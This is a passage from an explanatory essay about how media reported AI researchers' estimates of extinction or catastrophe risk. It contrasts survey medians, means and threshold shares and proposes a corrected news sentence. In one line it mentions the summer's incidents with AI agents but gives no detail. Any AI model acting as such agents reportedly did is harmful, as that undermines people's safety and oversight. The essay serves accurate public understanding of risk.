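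The Czech site SMARTmania covered a series of video interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, a number he considers absurdly high. Alongside these estimates, SMARTmania reported both the mean (18%) and the median (10%) from AI Impacts' survey. It noted that Palisade had approached people through its own contacts, that safety teams were overrepresented, and that only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted had replied.

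The table shows what "10%" meant in these stories.

| Source of the figure | What the 10% is | Event and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, in the Los Angeles Times | one person's estimate, given as more than 10% | human extinction within the next decade |
| Hinton, in International Business Times | a figure that he called not unreasonable | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Nanda, in SMARTmania | the least that one person would say | human extinction, no deadline given |
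| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | the median answer to the general question | extinction or a similar loss of power, at any time |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | a threshold that 51% of respondents reached | the same, across three versions of the question |

Hubinger's answer is much more pessimistic than the survey's median, though both are about 10%. His figure covers only extinction within one decade, while the survey's general question set no time limit and also counted a permanent loss of power. If the risk were 10% in every decade, it would add up to about 41% over fifty years and 65% over a century. Hubinger may well expect the danger to be concentrated in the next few years, so these totals may not match what he would tell AI Impacts.

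Readers also can't tell from a single researcher's number how common that view is. In 2023, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so a reporter could find a respected researcher to quote for almost any figure in that range. Public statements are a poor sample because people who think the risk is negligible rarely resign over it or post about it. Palisade acknowledges that its own interviews have this problem, and it has published 12 of the 22 it filmed.

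Other outlets used surveys to put the individual statements in context. The *Bloomberg* article on insider.gr recounts the summer's incidents with AI agents, the resignation and the "more than 10%", then turns to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel for the best available answer to whether AI will kill us all. It concludes that nobody knows, but "probably not", though the odds remain worryingly high. However, the panel was asked about a disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, so here too the number would belong to a different event. Readers could also confuse that 10%, which is a death toll, with the "more than 10%" quoted earlier in the article.

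Portfolio built its whole article on the contrast between the alarm of company insiders and AI Impacts' results, arguing that the worry is years old and reaches well beyond a few loud voices. It is the most complete of the accounts discussed here, giving the mean, the median, two threshold shares, the number of respondents and a warning that the question covers more than extinction. But while it reports that the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%, it gives no earlier figure for the mean, which rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Someone who read only that comparison would think that researchers' concern had doubled.

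### Why the figures come out this way

The ambiguity of "average" explains some of the errors. IT Brew's wording is the clearest example. Felton may have changed "average" to "mean", but Felton had the paper, in which Grace and colleagues label each statistic. The Hungarian and Czech articles also used their everyday words for "average", but both avoided confusion by naming the median next to it.

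The statistics that AI Impacts presented first probably mattered more. Its announcement and abstract give medians and shares of respondents, and outlets in January 2024 mostly repeated one or the other. IT Brew, Felton and Scientific American all left out the mean of 16.2%, which appears only in a table and a chart in the paper. Reporters did look beyond the abstract, since the 57.8% comes from the body of the paper, but that is also a share, and it appears in a sentence they could adapt. If AI Impacts had announced "a median of 5% and a mean of 16%", some outlets would presumably have printed both. These are individual cases, so they can't show what coverage as a whole was like.

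Limited headline space is one reason journalists drop qualifications such as "at least", but it can't be the only one, because FOX 9 kept the phrase in its headline and dropped it in its text. Another reason is that "58% said there is a 5% chance" sounds like an ordinary poll result, in which a percentage of people agree with a statement. "58% gave a probability of 5% or more" contains two different kinds of percentage, and a writer in a hurry may not notice that removing "or more" changes the meaning.

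Researchers also routinely use the median for skewed data such as incomes, and Grace and colleagues give only medians for several other probability questions in the same paper, such as the chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level AI. That habit would explain why nobody thought a median for extinction needed justifying. It doesn't explain why AI Impacts averaged probabilities for the dates, though the group may have kept its method from the 2016 round.

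Some critics suspect that AI Impacts wants to alarm people. Scientific American notes that the group has received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity, and some researchers told the magazine that this may have shaped the questions. Grace replies in the *FAQ* that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please anyone. The choice of statistic counts against the suspicion. AI Impacts could have truthfully announced that AI researchers put the risk of extinction or something similar at nearly one in six on average, but it led with the lower median. The threshold shares in the abstract are more alarming than the median, but they also show more about how opinions differ.

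On the same day, journalists presented the same figure as both reassuring and alarming. Business Insider wrote that there is "only" a 5% chance, and FOX 9 that AI brings "at least" a 5% chance. IT Brew opened with "Phew", then wondered whether 5% was good or bad news, and Grace told its reporter, "I think it's totally bad news". The outlets used the number already in circulation and set the tone through their wording. If they had searched the paper for a number to suit their tone, the alarming ones would have picked the 16.2% or the 51%, and the reassuring ones might have pointed out that most respondents gave less than 10%.

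The stories of September 2026 have a simpler cause, which is that a resignation is more newsworthy than a survey from December 2024, even one whose results have only just appeared. Portfolio points out that the survey data were more than 18 months old at publication. A reporter could fairly argue that Hubinger's estimate reflects recent events and the survey doesn't. That is a reason to print his figure under his name, next to the older survey result and its date.

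### A model sentence

Each part of the following sentence would need correcting before it ran in a news story on the latest round of the survey: "AI researchers see a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity."

The sentence should replace "AI researchers" with a description of the people who answered, 1,489 authors of papers at six leading venues. "See" suggests that they agree, so the sentence should give the median and say that it is the median. "Wipe out humanity" leaves out half of the question, which also covered a permanent and severe loss of human power. The sentence should also include the mean of 18%, which is nearly twice the median, to show that many answers were much higher.

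The last part is the share of respondents at or above a threshold. The share who gave 10% or more was 51%, but this adds almost nothing because a median of 10% already implies that at least half did. The share who gave 25% or more, which was 26%, is more informative. With a median of 5%, as on the general question in 2023, the share who gave 10% or more would be the better choice.

The repaired sentence reads:

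In December 2024, AI Impacts asked authors at six leading AI venues how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Among the 1,489 who answered one of three versions of the question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%. About a quarter said 25% or more.

For the general question in 2023, the second half would read "among the 1,321 who answered, the middle answer was 5%, the mean was 16%, and 47% said 10% or more." A separate sentence can give the response rate, which was 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024.

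A headline doesn't have room for all this, but it can give the median and one share, as in "Typical AI researcher puts risk of catastrophe at 10%, but a quarter say 25% or more." Both figures are easy to understand because they come from counting people. The mean can go in the article, which has room to explain that a minority of very high answers raises it.
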